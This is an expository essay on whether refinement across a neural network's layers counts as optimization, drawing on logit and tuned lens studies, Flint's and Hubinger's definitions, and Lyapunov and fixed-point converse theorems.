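# Whether layer-by-layer refinement in a neural network is optimization or only the computation of a function

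## What layer-by-layer refinement is, and two meanings of optimization

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many smaller functions, called layers, that run one after another. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new vector to the next layer. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can also turn the vectors between layers into words, and they often find what looks like a rough answer in the middle layers and a better one in later layers. Some writers conclude that such a network optimizes while it runs, and others reply that it only computes a function in stages. Part of the disagreement is about the word "optimization", which has two careful definitions in the literature. A tree,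 for example, counts as optimizing under only one of them.

### The forward pass and the residual stream

A *forward pass* is one run of a trained network from input to output, with its weights fixed. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector that reaches it. It computes a correction and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector that arrives at layer l, and F_l is what that layer computes from it. (In a transformer, F_l also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is just the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

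Because the vector has the same number of entries at every layer, one can take h_l from a middle layer and apply the final step that normally converts only the last vector into probabilities. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this trick, the *logit lens*, in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It isn't guaranteed to work. A network could compute the same function while rotating its vector arbitrarily between layers, as the post points out, and the middle readings would then be gibberish. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the readings mostly made sense.

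In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, for example, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, and then the word "fleur" with the translation missing. On prompts of this kind, no sensible answer has noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word "flower" becomes the most probable, although the prompt contains no English. The Chinese word 花 overtakes it only in the last few layers.

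*Refinement*, then, means that successive layers change the same provisional answer, moving it toward the final or the correct one. But "flower" may not be a draft of 花. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the middle layers work in a space of concepts that lies close to English, in which case they are not drafting a translation. The final answer also need not be the correct one. When nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper about its successor GPT-3, the early guess after "model with 175" was "million", and later layers settled on a comma, though the right token was "billion". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that later layers replace some 60 to 80 percent of early top guesses.

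### Why training is a separate matter

Training sets the weights. An algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, runs the network on many examples, measures the error with a loss function, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody disputes that this is optimization. But during a forward pass, the weights stay fixed and only the vectors change. A standard pass doesn't compute the loss, and it has no access to the correct answer needed to do so.

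A product of optimization need not itself optimize. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. The cap's designer was optimizing when they searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The dispute about refinement is whether a forward pass resembles the designer or the cap.

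### Looped networks

In an ordinary network, each layer has its own weights, so each step is a different operation. A *looped network* applies the same layers several times in one forward pass. For example, the models in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) have sixteen blocks, and blocks 8 to 11 form the loop. A pass with ten rounds uses the same 268 million weights ten times. Many looped networks also have *input injection*, where every round receives the original input along with the current state.

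A rule with one number shows why this matters. Each round replaces the state s with s/2 + e, where e is the input. With e = 3, a start at 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on up toward 6, while a start at 100 gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on down toward 6. The rule maps 6 to itself, so 6 is a *fixed point*, a state that the next step leaves unchanged. Without the injection, e supplies only the initial value of s and each round just halves it, so every run approaches 0 whatever the input was. In the version with injection, e is the *question*, which determines the right answer, and the initial s is only the *starting guess*, which doesn't affect the value the process approaches.

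Trained loops can converge toward a fixed point. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, started the state of a small language model from random noise and measured how much its predictions changed from one round to the next. The KL divergence between successive predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.39 at the second round to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. This result comes from a single training run. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that whether training produces fixed points depends on the input injection and on the range of loop counts that the training setup favors.

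An ordinary transformer receives its input once, at the first layer, with no injection at later layers. The residual stream therefore has to carry both the question and the provisional answer.

### Flint's definition: where a process ends up

Alex Flint, in the 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization by outcomes. An *optimizing system* tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even after *perturbations*, which are outside changes to its state while the process is running. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it ends at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if it is nudged as it rolls. Billiard balls always come to rest too, but they don't qualify because moving one while it rolls changes where they stop. The bottle cap also fails the definition. Water in a closed bottle stays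 there, so the target set is no smaller than the set of starting states, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

Flint's main example is a program that computes the square root of two. It uses the objective (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum of zero at √2. Starting from x = 1, it repeats one instruction:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

The expression 4x(x² − 2) is the slope of the objective at x, so each round takes a small step downhill. The program stops when the slope is practically zero. With these numbers, the first round moves x to 1.004, and after a hundred rounds x is about 1.29. The program stops after roughly 1,300 rounds, with x at 1.41421356.

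Suppose someone interrupts the program halfway and overwrites x with 5. The next round computes the slope at 5, which is 460, and moves x to 4.54. The round after that moves it to about 4.20. The program eventually reaches the same answer as before. Flint remarks that this is unusual for software. Most programs crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrites a variable partway through, unless nothing reads that variable afterward.

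The program is robust only to changes in x. If the 2 in the formula is changed to a 3, the program converges to √3 instead. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a tiny change gives it a new target and leaves it an optimizing system; the ball in the valley is not retargetable. Even for x, the basin is smaller than the essay suggests. The essay allows any floating-point number as a starting estimate, but with the essay's step size, overwriting x with 0 stops the program, since the slope there is zero; overwriting it with −1 sends it to −√2; and overwriting it with anything above about 22.4 makes the steps overshoot further each time, so x diverges. This is consistent with the definition, since Flint grants that every basin has limits, but it makes the definition harder to apply to a network. If a network fails to recover from a change, there may be no basin, or the change may only have been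 too large.

A review beneath the essay calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a disturbed state that is still in the basin will by definition end in the target set. This is right for the ball and the program. It is less clear for a network whose layers all differ, because a state that would still lead to the right answer from layer 3 may not do so from layer 30, where fewer steps remain and those steps do other things. Such a network needs a separate basin for each layer, and whether it recovers from a late disturbance has to be established separately.

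### Hubinger's definition: what a process contains

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A system is an optimizer if it searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent on weights meets this condition, and so does a route planner that compares routes by length. A trained network could meet it too, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the plan with the best result. In that case the training algorithm is the *base optimizer* and the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta". Hubinger and his co-authors wanted the concept because the network's objective may differ from the loss function used to train it.

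Under this definition, reliably producing an outcome is not enough to make a system an optimizer. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "mechanistic" and mentioned Flint's post as another attempt at the same problem. He argued for looking inside a model because one that searches and one that uses many rules of thumb can produce the same outputs on every training example yet generalize very differently. Behavior in training also doesn't show what a searching model is searching for. If a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, nobody can tell from the training runs whether the model heads for exits or for arrows.

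The two definitions classify trees differently. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it sprouts a new trunk when cut down at the base. Hubinger and colleagues mention plants as organisms that merely carry out heuristics selected by evolution. The ball in the valley is presumably also an optimizing system only under Flint's definition, since it compares no options and contains no objective. The square-root program seems to satisfy both definitions, but a detail of Flint's code makes this less clear. In every round, the program calculates the value of the objective and stores it in a variable with that name, but no other line reads the variable. The steps depend only on the slope, which has its own formula, so the program would run exactly as before if the objective were deleted. Whether it would then still contain an "explicitly represented" objective depends on how one interprets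 that phrase.

### The verdict on feed-forward networks

The two sides agree about feed-forward networks, which pass information once from bottom to top, without loops. Hubinger and colleagues hold that image classifiers are products of optimization but do not, in general, optimize anything themselves. When Flint compares his concept with Eric Drexler's classification of AI systems, he lists a face-recognition program that uses a feed-forward network as an AI system but not an optimizing system. He gives no argument for this, but the reason may be that a forward pass goes through a fixed list of operations and stops, much like ordinary software, which tends to break if someone changes its variables.

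Refinement makes that much less obvious. Compare the instruction in the square-root program with the update of the residual stream:

x ← x − 0.001 · (slope at x)

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Both keep a running state and add to it a correction computed from that state. If F_l points downhill on some quantity, the network does something very like what the program does. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) argues for roughly this in residual networks, the family of image classifiers that made the additive update popular. It argues that a block approximates a step of gradient descent on the loss, changing the activations (the vectors) but not the weights. The block has no access to the loss, but training has given it a correction whose direction tends to lower the loss. There is also some evidence that later layers make up for errors of earlier ones, from several studies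 of "self-repair" cited in *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026). If a face recognizer's layers did that reliably, and from a wide enough range of states, Flint's own definition would count against his verdict.

It is still doubtful that this condition holds. The program repeats one rule until the slope vanishes, whereas a feed-forward network applies a different F_l at every layer and stops after the last one, whether or not the answer has settled. The program also stores the 2 whose square root it computes separately from x, so overwriting x leaves the 2 intact. In the face recognizer, overwriting h_l may erase the photograph along with the provisional answer, and no later layer could be expected to recover from that. A fair test would hold the photograph fixed and disturb only the running estimate of whose face it is. The network could still be optimizing if different photographs led to different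 names, just as the program still optimizes when it is given 3 and finds √3. Showing that the network approaches its answer gradually could not replace this test, because billiard balls also slow down gradually without optimizing anything.

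## Whether the layers improve one answer or do different jobs in turn

One can compute the square root of two in far fewer rounds than Flint's program needs by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly averaging the guess with 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.414216, which is off by two millionths. Working out (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 also takes three steps, which give 7, then 35, then 29. In the first calculation, 1.5 is already a rough value of the answer, but in the second, 7 is only an input to the next step.

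The first calculation is refinement and the second is *staged processing*. Refinement in a network requires that the same method can read an answer to the same question from the state after each layer, and that each answer is on average closer to the final or the correct answer than the one before it. In staged processing, early layers produce something other than an answer, which later layers use. For example, early layers might join the pieces of a word or look up a fact.

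Leaving out one round of the square-root calculation makes the result slightly less accurate. In the other calculation, leaving out "× 5" gives 1 instead of 29, and swapping the last two steps gives 5. Researchers therefore delete and swap layers to find out which kind of process a network runs.

An election count is a borderline case of refinement. It meets both conditions, because each batch of ballots changes the provisional result, which tends to move toward the final one. But no batch corrects an earlier batch, and counting the same ballots again wouldn't improve the result. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), a review of vision in brains and machines, uses a stricter definition. It calls an algorithm iterative if it applies a computation that improves a guess, and repeating that computation on the improved guess improves it further. The square-root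 calculation is iterative in this sense and the election count is not.

### How the two lenses work

The final step that the logit lens applies to a middle vector has three parts. It rescales the vector to a standard size, multiplies the result by the *unembedding matrix*, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. If "Unembed" stands for all of this, the network's real output is

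output = Unembed(h_l + everything the later layers add)

because the residual stream is a running sum. The logit lens drops the second term:

LogitLens(h_l) = Unembed(h_l)

So it shows what the network would output if all remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens can be misleading. Suppose the later layers add the same large vector whatever the input. The network can rely on that vector, so a reading taken before it is added will be off. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens systematically favors some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In BLOOM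 and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l supplies what the later layers add on average. The matrix A_l compensates for layers that encode the same information in different directions. Belrose and colleagues ran the trained network on text, kept its weights fixed, and adjusted A_l and b_l until the reading at layer l was as close as possible to the network's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this gives sensible readings long before layer 21, where the logit lens starts to give them. A correction trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers too, with only slightly worse predictions. This suggests that neighboring layers encode the provisional answer in much the same way, as refinement requires.

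### Distance to the final answer and distance to the correct one

Many studies plot how far the reading at each layer is from the network's own final output, usually with the KL divergence:

D_l = KL(final output ‖ reading at layer l)

With the logit lens, the reading after the last layer is the final output, so D must be zero there in any network, even one with random weights. The curve's fall to zero is therefore partly a result of how D is measured, and only its shape can be informative.

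A smooth approach to the final state is weak evidence that the layers are improving one answer, because random steps can produce it too. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. After l layers, the average squared distance to the endpoint is 32 − l, so it shrinks by exactly one per layer. But the average squared distance to any target chosen in advance grows by one per layer, so the layers aren't improving anything.

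With the tuned lens, the curve also falls because the lens is trained to imitate the final output, which gets easier when fewer layers remain. Belrose and colleagues had a good reason to train it this way, because a lens trained on the correct answers might learn to solve part of the task itself. Its readings would then overstate what the network had computed by that layer.

Distance to the correct answer doesn't have to reach zero, or even fall. Belrose and colleagues also report *perplexity*, which is low if the reading gives high probability to the token that comes next in the text. In the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters, perplexity tended to fall from layer to layer. This is better evidence of refinement, because perplexity could have risen if the last layers had made the predictions worse. But it isn't entirely independent of the final output, because the lens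 approximates an output that is good at predicting text, so a closer approximation will usually lower perplexity too.

### Image classifiers and the slope of the loss

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* had already compared layers with the correct answer, in image classifiers. Its argument starts from a standard approximation. If a block (a small group of layers) adds a small correction F to the vector h, the loss changes by roughly the product of F and the slope of the loss at h:

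L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · g

Here g is the vector of slopes, one for each entry of h, and F · g is negative if the correction points downhill. Applying this to one block after another gives

L(final h) ≈ L(first h) + F_1 · g_1 + F_2 · g_2 + …

Training makes the left side small, so it pushes the sum of the products below zero. It doesn't force every product below zero, since one block's product could make the sum negative while the others were zero or positive. The approximation also fails for large corrections.

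Whether each block does its share therefore has to be measured. The experiments measured the cosine between F and g at each block of four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The cosine is −1 if the correction points straight downhill and 0 if it is perpendicular to the slope. It was negative at every block, on both training and validation images, and in the deeper networks it was most negative at the higher blocks. The accuracy of a classifier attached after each block of the last stage also rose very gradually from one block to the next.

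But the values are small. A gradient descent step has a cosine of exactly −1 with the gradient, while the last block of the 110-layer network had a cosine of about −0.1. Chance doesn't explain this, because two random directions in that block's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Still, only about 1 percent of the correction's squared length lies along the downhill direction, and the rest is perpendicular to it. The measurements support the paper's claim that the correction tends to lower the loss, but the paper's description of a block as approximating a step of gradient descent is much harder to defend.

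The last five blocks mostly helped borderline images, those whose classification would flip with a small change in probability. The next block often corrected such an image but made results somewhat worse for images the network already classified correctly. On the test images, the loss increased after the final block. Measuring distance to the final output could not have shown this increase, because that distance is zero at the end by definition.

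In two of the four networks, however, the first blocks changed the vector by up to twice its length, and deleting the first one ruined the predictions. The other two networks have extra layers between their stages that change the size of the representation. These layers apparently do the work that the first blocks do in the other networks, so deleting any one block did less damage.

The paper also tested the stricter notion of iteration by running the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times, with its output scaled down to keep the values from growing too large. Accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 percent, but that is a gain of only about five images out of about 51, and the loss on the full test set increased. A single block can apparently do a little more of the same work when repeated, but this is weak support for calling it iterative.

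### The first half of a language model

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. In a second experiment, they swapped each pair of neighboring layers. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions.

The first layer was a clear exception. Deleting it or swapping it with the second layer spread the model's probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer belongs to the step that turns tokens into vectors. In the Pythia models, part of this layer receives only the current token as input, so that part can't be improving a prediction that depends on the rest of the sentence.

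They propose four stages with fuzzy boundaries. The earliest layers combine pieces of words and names into units, and the next ones build up features of the context. Around the middle, the model starts to convert these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice. During the second stage, the logit lens shows very little progress toward a prediction, but other researchers can extract increasing amounts of information from successive layers, for example about places and dates. Something other than the answer is therefore improving in these layers, which fits staged processing, even if the work within the stage is gradual.

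Gupta and colleagues seem to contradict this, because with the tuned lens they find a guess at the first layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top guesses there are among the ten most common tokens, which make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. They interpret these as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has taken in the context. But common tokens would also come out on top if the vector at layer 1 held no information about the next token, because the best a tuned lens could then do is output the average of the final predictions.

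Gupta and colleagues tested a related worry, that the lens's training favors common tokens. They cut the weight of the token "the" in that training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still among the two most frequent early guesses. They conclude that the guess comes from the vectors and not from the lens. But when they read the same models with the logit lens, the early guesses are mostly rare tokens. They plausibly attribute this to the logit lens failing on early layers. Still, early guesses that change from common to rare tokens with the choice of lens are poor evidence that the model has a first draft at that depth.

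One of their experiments needs no lens. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. At the position where the answer comes out, they replaced the vector in one layer with the vector from the same layer of another run, in which the model was labeling a text as "positive" or "negative". If they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but if they did it after roughly the middle, it answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". The two halves of the network apparently do different jobs, with the first settling which answers are possible and the second choosing among them.

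### The second half

The best evidence for refinement in language models comes from the second half of their layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school-level math problems, and repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models. Around the middle layers, the logit lens readings begin to approach the final output, and their top five tokens begin to match the final top five. This alone could be the built-in fall, but at the same depth, the size of what each layer adds also drops sharply relative to the vector it is added to, and that measurement doesn't use the logit lens.

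Csordás and colleagues also skipped single layers and recorded how much this changed the contributions of all later layers. The change was large for layers in the first half of the network and small for those in the second. They then skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect on those tokens, except for some layers at the very top. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. They conclude that the second half refines the probabilities for the current token and computes little that anything else uses.

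This rules out a long assembly line in the second half, where each layer would need the previous layer's output, but it is consistent with both the square-root calculation and the election count. Skipping a step in an iterative process makes the next correction start from a worse guess, but how much that correction changes depends on the size of the steps. In the averaging method from the beginning of this section, skipping the first round changes the next correction from −0.083 to +0.5. In Flint's program, which takes tiny steps, skipping the first round changes each later correction by less than 2 percent. Late layers that barely react to one another could therefore be counting votes or taking very small steps downhill.

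Lad and colleagues suspect that many small subnetworks each contribute to the prediction, so losing one does little harm. They also find neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens and others that lower it. The last layers may be another separate stage, where the neurons that lower probabilities become more common. Swapping the last two layers badly damages the Pythia models, but GPT-2 mostly keeps its predictions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions are small for a long stretch, then grow again in the last few layers.

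If the layers work in stages, problems with more steps should also need later layers, because only later layers can use an earlier step's result. Csordás and colleagues tested this with questions that chain several facts and with math problems of increasing difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. The layers that mattered were equally deep for easy and hard problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse of depth in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, though it notes that the measures of depth need better validation. Gupta and colleagues do find differences between tokens. On average, words like "the" first become the top guess around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. The findings are compatible, because an easy answer can appear early even if later layers keep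 adjusting its probability.

Bigger models don't seem to add new stages. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each layer of the small model best predicted layers at the same relative depth in the large one, so the large model seems to go through the same sequence in smaller steps. This fits a sequence of different jobs, each done gradually, at least as well as it fits one answer that improves from the first layer to the last.

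### Models that predict tables

Tabular models offer a cleaner test because their task is fixed. Such a model receives a table of labeled examples, such as bank customers marked by whether they left, and predicts the labels of new rows in one forward pass. *Is One Layer Enough?* tested six of these models on 49 data sets with two classes each. It scored the predictions read from every layer against the *true* labels, so the scoring method did not guarantee that later layers would do better.

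To get these readings, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model's output component for each layer. Predictions were already good in early layers. In all six models they improved abruptly at some depth, and in some they then kept improving in small steps. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage. TabICL and LimiX-2M suffered less from this, probably because they process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the first layer. Skipping a middle or late layer did little damage, and later layers often made up for it. Running a layer twice slightly improved TabPFN(v1) and LimiX-16M, as one would expect if those layers refine the answer. But swapping layers did more harm than it does in language models, so the order of the layers matters even where a single layer can be skipped. The researchers point out that a swap disturbs two layers at once, which may be harder to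 recover from.

The paper distinguishes two hypotheses about such networks. The *circuit* hypothesis is that parts of a network have specialized roles along particular paths. The *iterative inference* hypothesis is that each layer makes a small improvement to a shared representation. The paper calls them "non-competing", and its results support this. In most of these models, the middle and late layers seem to refine the representation, while the first layers mostly translate the input into a form that the rest can use.

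Its last experiment replaced six different layers with a single layer that runs six times. The looped model had 750,154 parameters instead of 3,717,514 and performed almost as well as the original, while a single layer that ran once did clearly worse. The researchers take this as a sign that depth mainly serves to repeat a computation. The result does show that the task doesn't require six different sets of weights, but the same layer may still do a different job each time it runs. A computer's processor uses the same circuits to improve an estimate of √2 by repeated averaging as it does to work out (3 + 4) × 5 − 6, where each step is a different operation.

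## The argument that any staged computation can be described as converging

Someone who adds 478 and 256 on paper works from right to left. The units give 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so they write 3 and carry 1, and the hundreds give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Suppose a machine does the same and stores each digit in an output register that starts at 000. The register then reads 004, 034 and finally 734. The number of wrong digits falls from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0, so one could say that column addition converges on its answer by minimizing this number.

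Hardly anyone would call this optimization, but a similar description is available for every computation that finishes. This is the main objection to calling refinement in a network optimization. In steps, the argument is:

1. A computation that ends in an answer passes through a series of states, and the last state contains the answer.
2. For any such series, one can define a quantity that is zero at the last state and larger at every earlier one, such as the distance from the last state or the number of steps left.
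3. The computation brings this quantity to zero.
4. A process that brings a quantity to its lowest value minimizes it, and minimizing a quantity is optimization.
5. So every computation that ends in an answer is optimization, and calling a network's forward pass optimization says nothing about the network.

The first three premises are true. The distance from the last state may rise along the way, but the number of steps left falls by one with each step. That number is also a well-defined function of the state, because a deterministic program that stops can't be in exactly the same state twice. If it returned to a state, it would repeat what it did after the first time and never stop. In a network with 32 layers, the number of layers left falls from 32 to 0 whether the weights are trained or random, and the distance to the network's own final output also ends at zero.

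The remaining premise, premise 4, seems wrong to me as a general claim, because what happened in one run doesn't show what the process tends to do. A billiard ball's distance from its resting place falls to zero, but the ball would have stopped elsewhere if someone had nudged it. Under Flint's definition, one run isn't enough, since an optimizing system must reach its target from a whole basin of starting states. But a version of the argument works against that definition too.

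### The one-shot solver and its output register

In 2020, a reader of *The ground of optimization* objected in the comments that Flint's definition requires a process that moves toward its target over time. The reader's counterexample was a program that minimizes convex (bowl-shaped) functions by algebra alone. Given (x − 3)², for instance, the program would find the slope, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x = 3. It has no starting guess and never gets gradually closer to 3, yet its purpose is to solve optimization problems. Flint granted that his definition departs from the ordinary use of "optimization" here, and replied that he was interested in processes that keep moving toward a target despite disturbances.

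Another reader thought the solver does fit the definition. The solver has to store its solution in a register, which can contain anything beforehand. The basin of attraction is then every possible content of the register, and the target is the correct one. The first reader objected that this applies to "literally any deterministic program with nonempty output", and asked whether every program was supposed to be an optimizer. The second reader answered "Pretty much, yes", going by the definition as given. This reader added that the solver's basin is as large as that of an iterative program working on a single register, and that the solver is if anything the better optimizer, because it reaches the target sooner.

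The first reader ended the exchange by saying that the solver is surely an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and that a definition of optimization should say in what sense. I think a definition should do this, though it is harder than it looks.

The point about the register is correct, but the register has a basin for a trivial reason. The adding machine writes to the register without ever reading it, so all thousand possible starting values lead to 734. A register that starts at 999, for example, changes to 994, then 934, then 734. The square-root program, however, reads its estimate in every round and computes the next step from it, so its basin depends on how the steps work, and some starting values lead elsewhere. A definition based only on starting and final values can't distinguish the two cases. Flint's clause about perturbations can distinguish them if it covers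 changes made after the machine has begun writing, because a digit altered after the machine writes it stays wrong.

### A falling quantity for anything that settles

One could answer premise 4 by reserving the word "optimization" for processes that reach the same target from many starting states. But a similar argument applies to these processes too, because for many of them mathematicians can prove that some quantity decreases throughout, even if nobody had that quantity in mind when they built the process.

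A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that falls at every step of a process until the process comes to rest. Mathematicians usually use one to prove that a system settles without solving the system's equations. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys results in the other direction, which show that a system known to settle has a Lyapunov function.

One construction, by José Massera, applies to equations that stay the same over time or repeat periodically. It requires a rest point that is *asymptotically stable*, meaning that states that start near it stay near it and approach it. Massera took a suitably scaled distance from the rest point and added it up over the system's entire future.

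The rule s ← s/2 + 3, whose fixed point is 6, shows how this works for a process that moves in steps. Starting from 0, the distances from 6 are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, which add up to 12. After one round, the remaining distances add up to 6, and after another they add up to 3. The sum has to fall because every round removes a term. The only thing left to prove is that the sum is finite, which requires convergence. The rule s ← 2s also has a fixed point, at 0, but starting from 1 it gives 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the distances from 0 add up to infinity.

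So the quantity falls by construction, but only a process that converges has such a quantity. Kellett notes that if states near a rest point merely stay near it without approaching it, there may be no Lyapunov function that depends on the state alone, even if the equations don't change over time.

Most of these theorems were first proved for processes in continuous time, but Kellett also mentions versions for processes that move in steps, including ones whose rule changes from step to step, as it does between the layers of an ordinary network. The larger obstacle is that the theorems assume the process never stops. A network with 32 layers stops after the last one, so we can't say whether it converges in the long run without specifying how it would continue. A looped network can at least run for more rounds.

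### Distances made to order

Related theorems concern fixed points. Stefan Banach proved that if each round of a rule multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed c below 1, the rule has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from every starting state. The space must also be *complete*, which roughly means that it has no gaps where a limit should be. The rule s ← s/2 + 3 is such a *contraction*. Runs that start at 0 and 100 are 100 apart, then 50, then 25.

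Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, ask the converse question of when a given rule has a distance under which it contracts. The oldest answer is a 1959 theorem by Czesław Bessaga. If the rule has exactly one fixed point and no cycles of two or more states, then for every c between 0 and 1 there is a complete distance under which each round shrinks all distances to at most c times their previous size.

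This condition doesn't mention convergence, and the doubling rule s ← 2s meets it because only 0 is equal to its own double, its own quadruple and so on. A suitable distance between two numbers is the difference between their reciprocals, with the reciprocal of 0 counted as 0. The distance from 0 is then 1 for the number 1, 1/2 for the number 2 and 1/4 for the number 4. Every doubling halves all distances, so the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on converge to 0.

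A process that diverges by any normal standard can be described as converging, without changing the process, if one may choose the measure of distance freely and after the fact. With that freedom, even the claim that a process converges has almost no content.

A 1967 theorem by Philip Meyers closes this loophole. It supplies a new distance under which the same sequences converge to the same limits as under the original, but it requires much more of the process. The space must be compact (for ordinary numbers, this means bounded and including its endpoints), and the rule must be continuous. The rule must also have one fixed point and approach it from every start according to the original distance, and some region around the fixed point must shrink to it as a whole. Daskalakis and colleagues replace compactness with a weaker condition that allows unbounded spaces. Their new distance can also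 be used to work out how many rounds the process needs to get close to its fixed point, as measured by the original distance.

These theorems assume convergence and derive the new distance from it. To make distances shrink, the proof counts the steps that a state needs to get close to the fixed point. If n steps are left, a quantity like (1/c)^n shrinks by exactly the factor c at each step, whatever the steps consist of. This is a more formal version of the "number of steps left" from premise 2. Daskalakis and colleagues remark that one can't in general compute this number efficiently, so the distance may be of little help to anyone who hasn't already run the process.

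The factor c is also arbitrary. For the same process, we can choose a distance that shrinks to 90 percent in each round or one that shrinks to 1 percent, so a fast rate of contraction may reflect the choice of distance more than the process. Something similar holds for processes that don't all end at a single point. A *complete Lyapunov function* falls everywhere except on the states to which a system can return if it receives arbitrarily small nudges on the way. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022) prove in *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative* that, for a large class of equations, one can prescribe how fast such a function falls, at least within any closed and bounded region that contains none of those states.

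But a measure found afterward can still be informative. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales the result to length 1. If the matrix doubles a vector's first entry and leaves the second alone, two vectors of length 1 in the directions (1, 2) and (1, 3) move apart in the first round, from a distance of about 0.14 to about 0.20, so the method isn't a contraction in the ordinary sense. But the ratio of each vector's second entry to its first halves every round, going from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1.5 in the first. Anyone can calculate this ratio from the vector alone, and unlike the number of steps left, it explains why the method works: the first entry grows relative to the second until only the first matters.

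### When any descent is steepest descent

A process that keeps lowering a quantity isn't necessarily doing gradient descent, because it may not take the steepest path down. But which path is steepest depends on how lengths and angles are defined. In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) study continuous-time systems with a *strict* Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls whenever the system isn't at rest. They prove that, at every state except the rest points, lengths and angles can be defined so that the system moves in the direction of steepest descent. The definition may differ from one state to another.

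Suppose a point spirals toward the center of a disk, moving one unit sideways for every unit inward. Its squared distance from the center keeps falling, but the steepest way down is straight inward, at 45 degrees to the point's motion. The direction of steepest descent is always perpendicular to the lines along which the quantity stays constant, which here are circles around the center. The proof therefore splits any small movement into a part along the circle and a part along the spiral, and defines a new geometry in which these two directions are perpendicular. In that geometry, the spiral is the steepest way down.

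The construction requires only that the actual motion lower the quantity by some amount. Bárta explains in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that different initial choices of lengths generally lead to different final geometries. Bárta also proves that if a smooth system spirals into a rest point in the way described here, no such geometry extends continuously to that point, whichever twice-differentiable quantity one picks. The spiral is therefore steepest descent everywhere except at its center.

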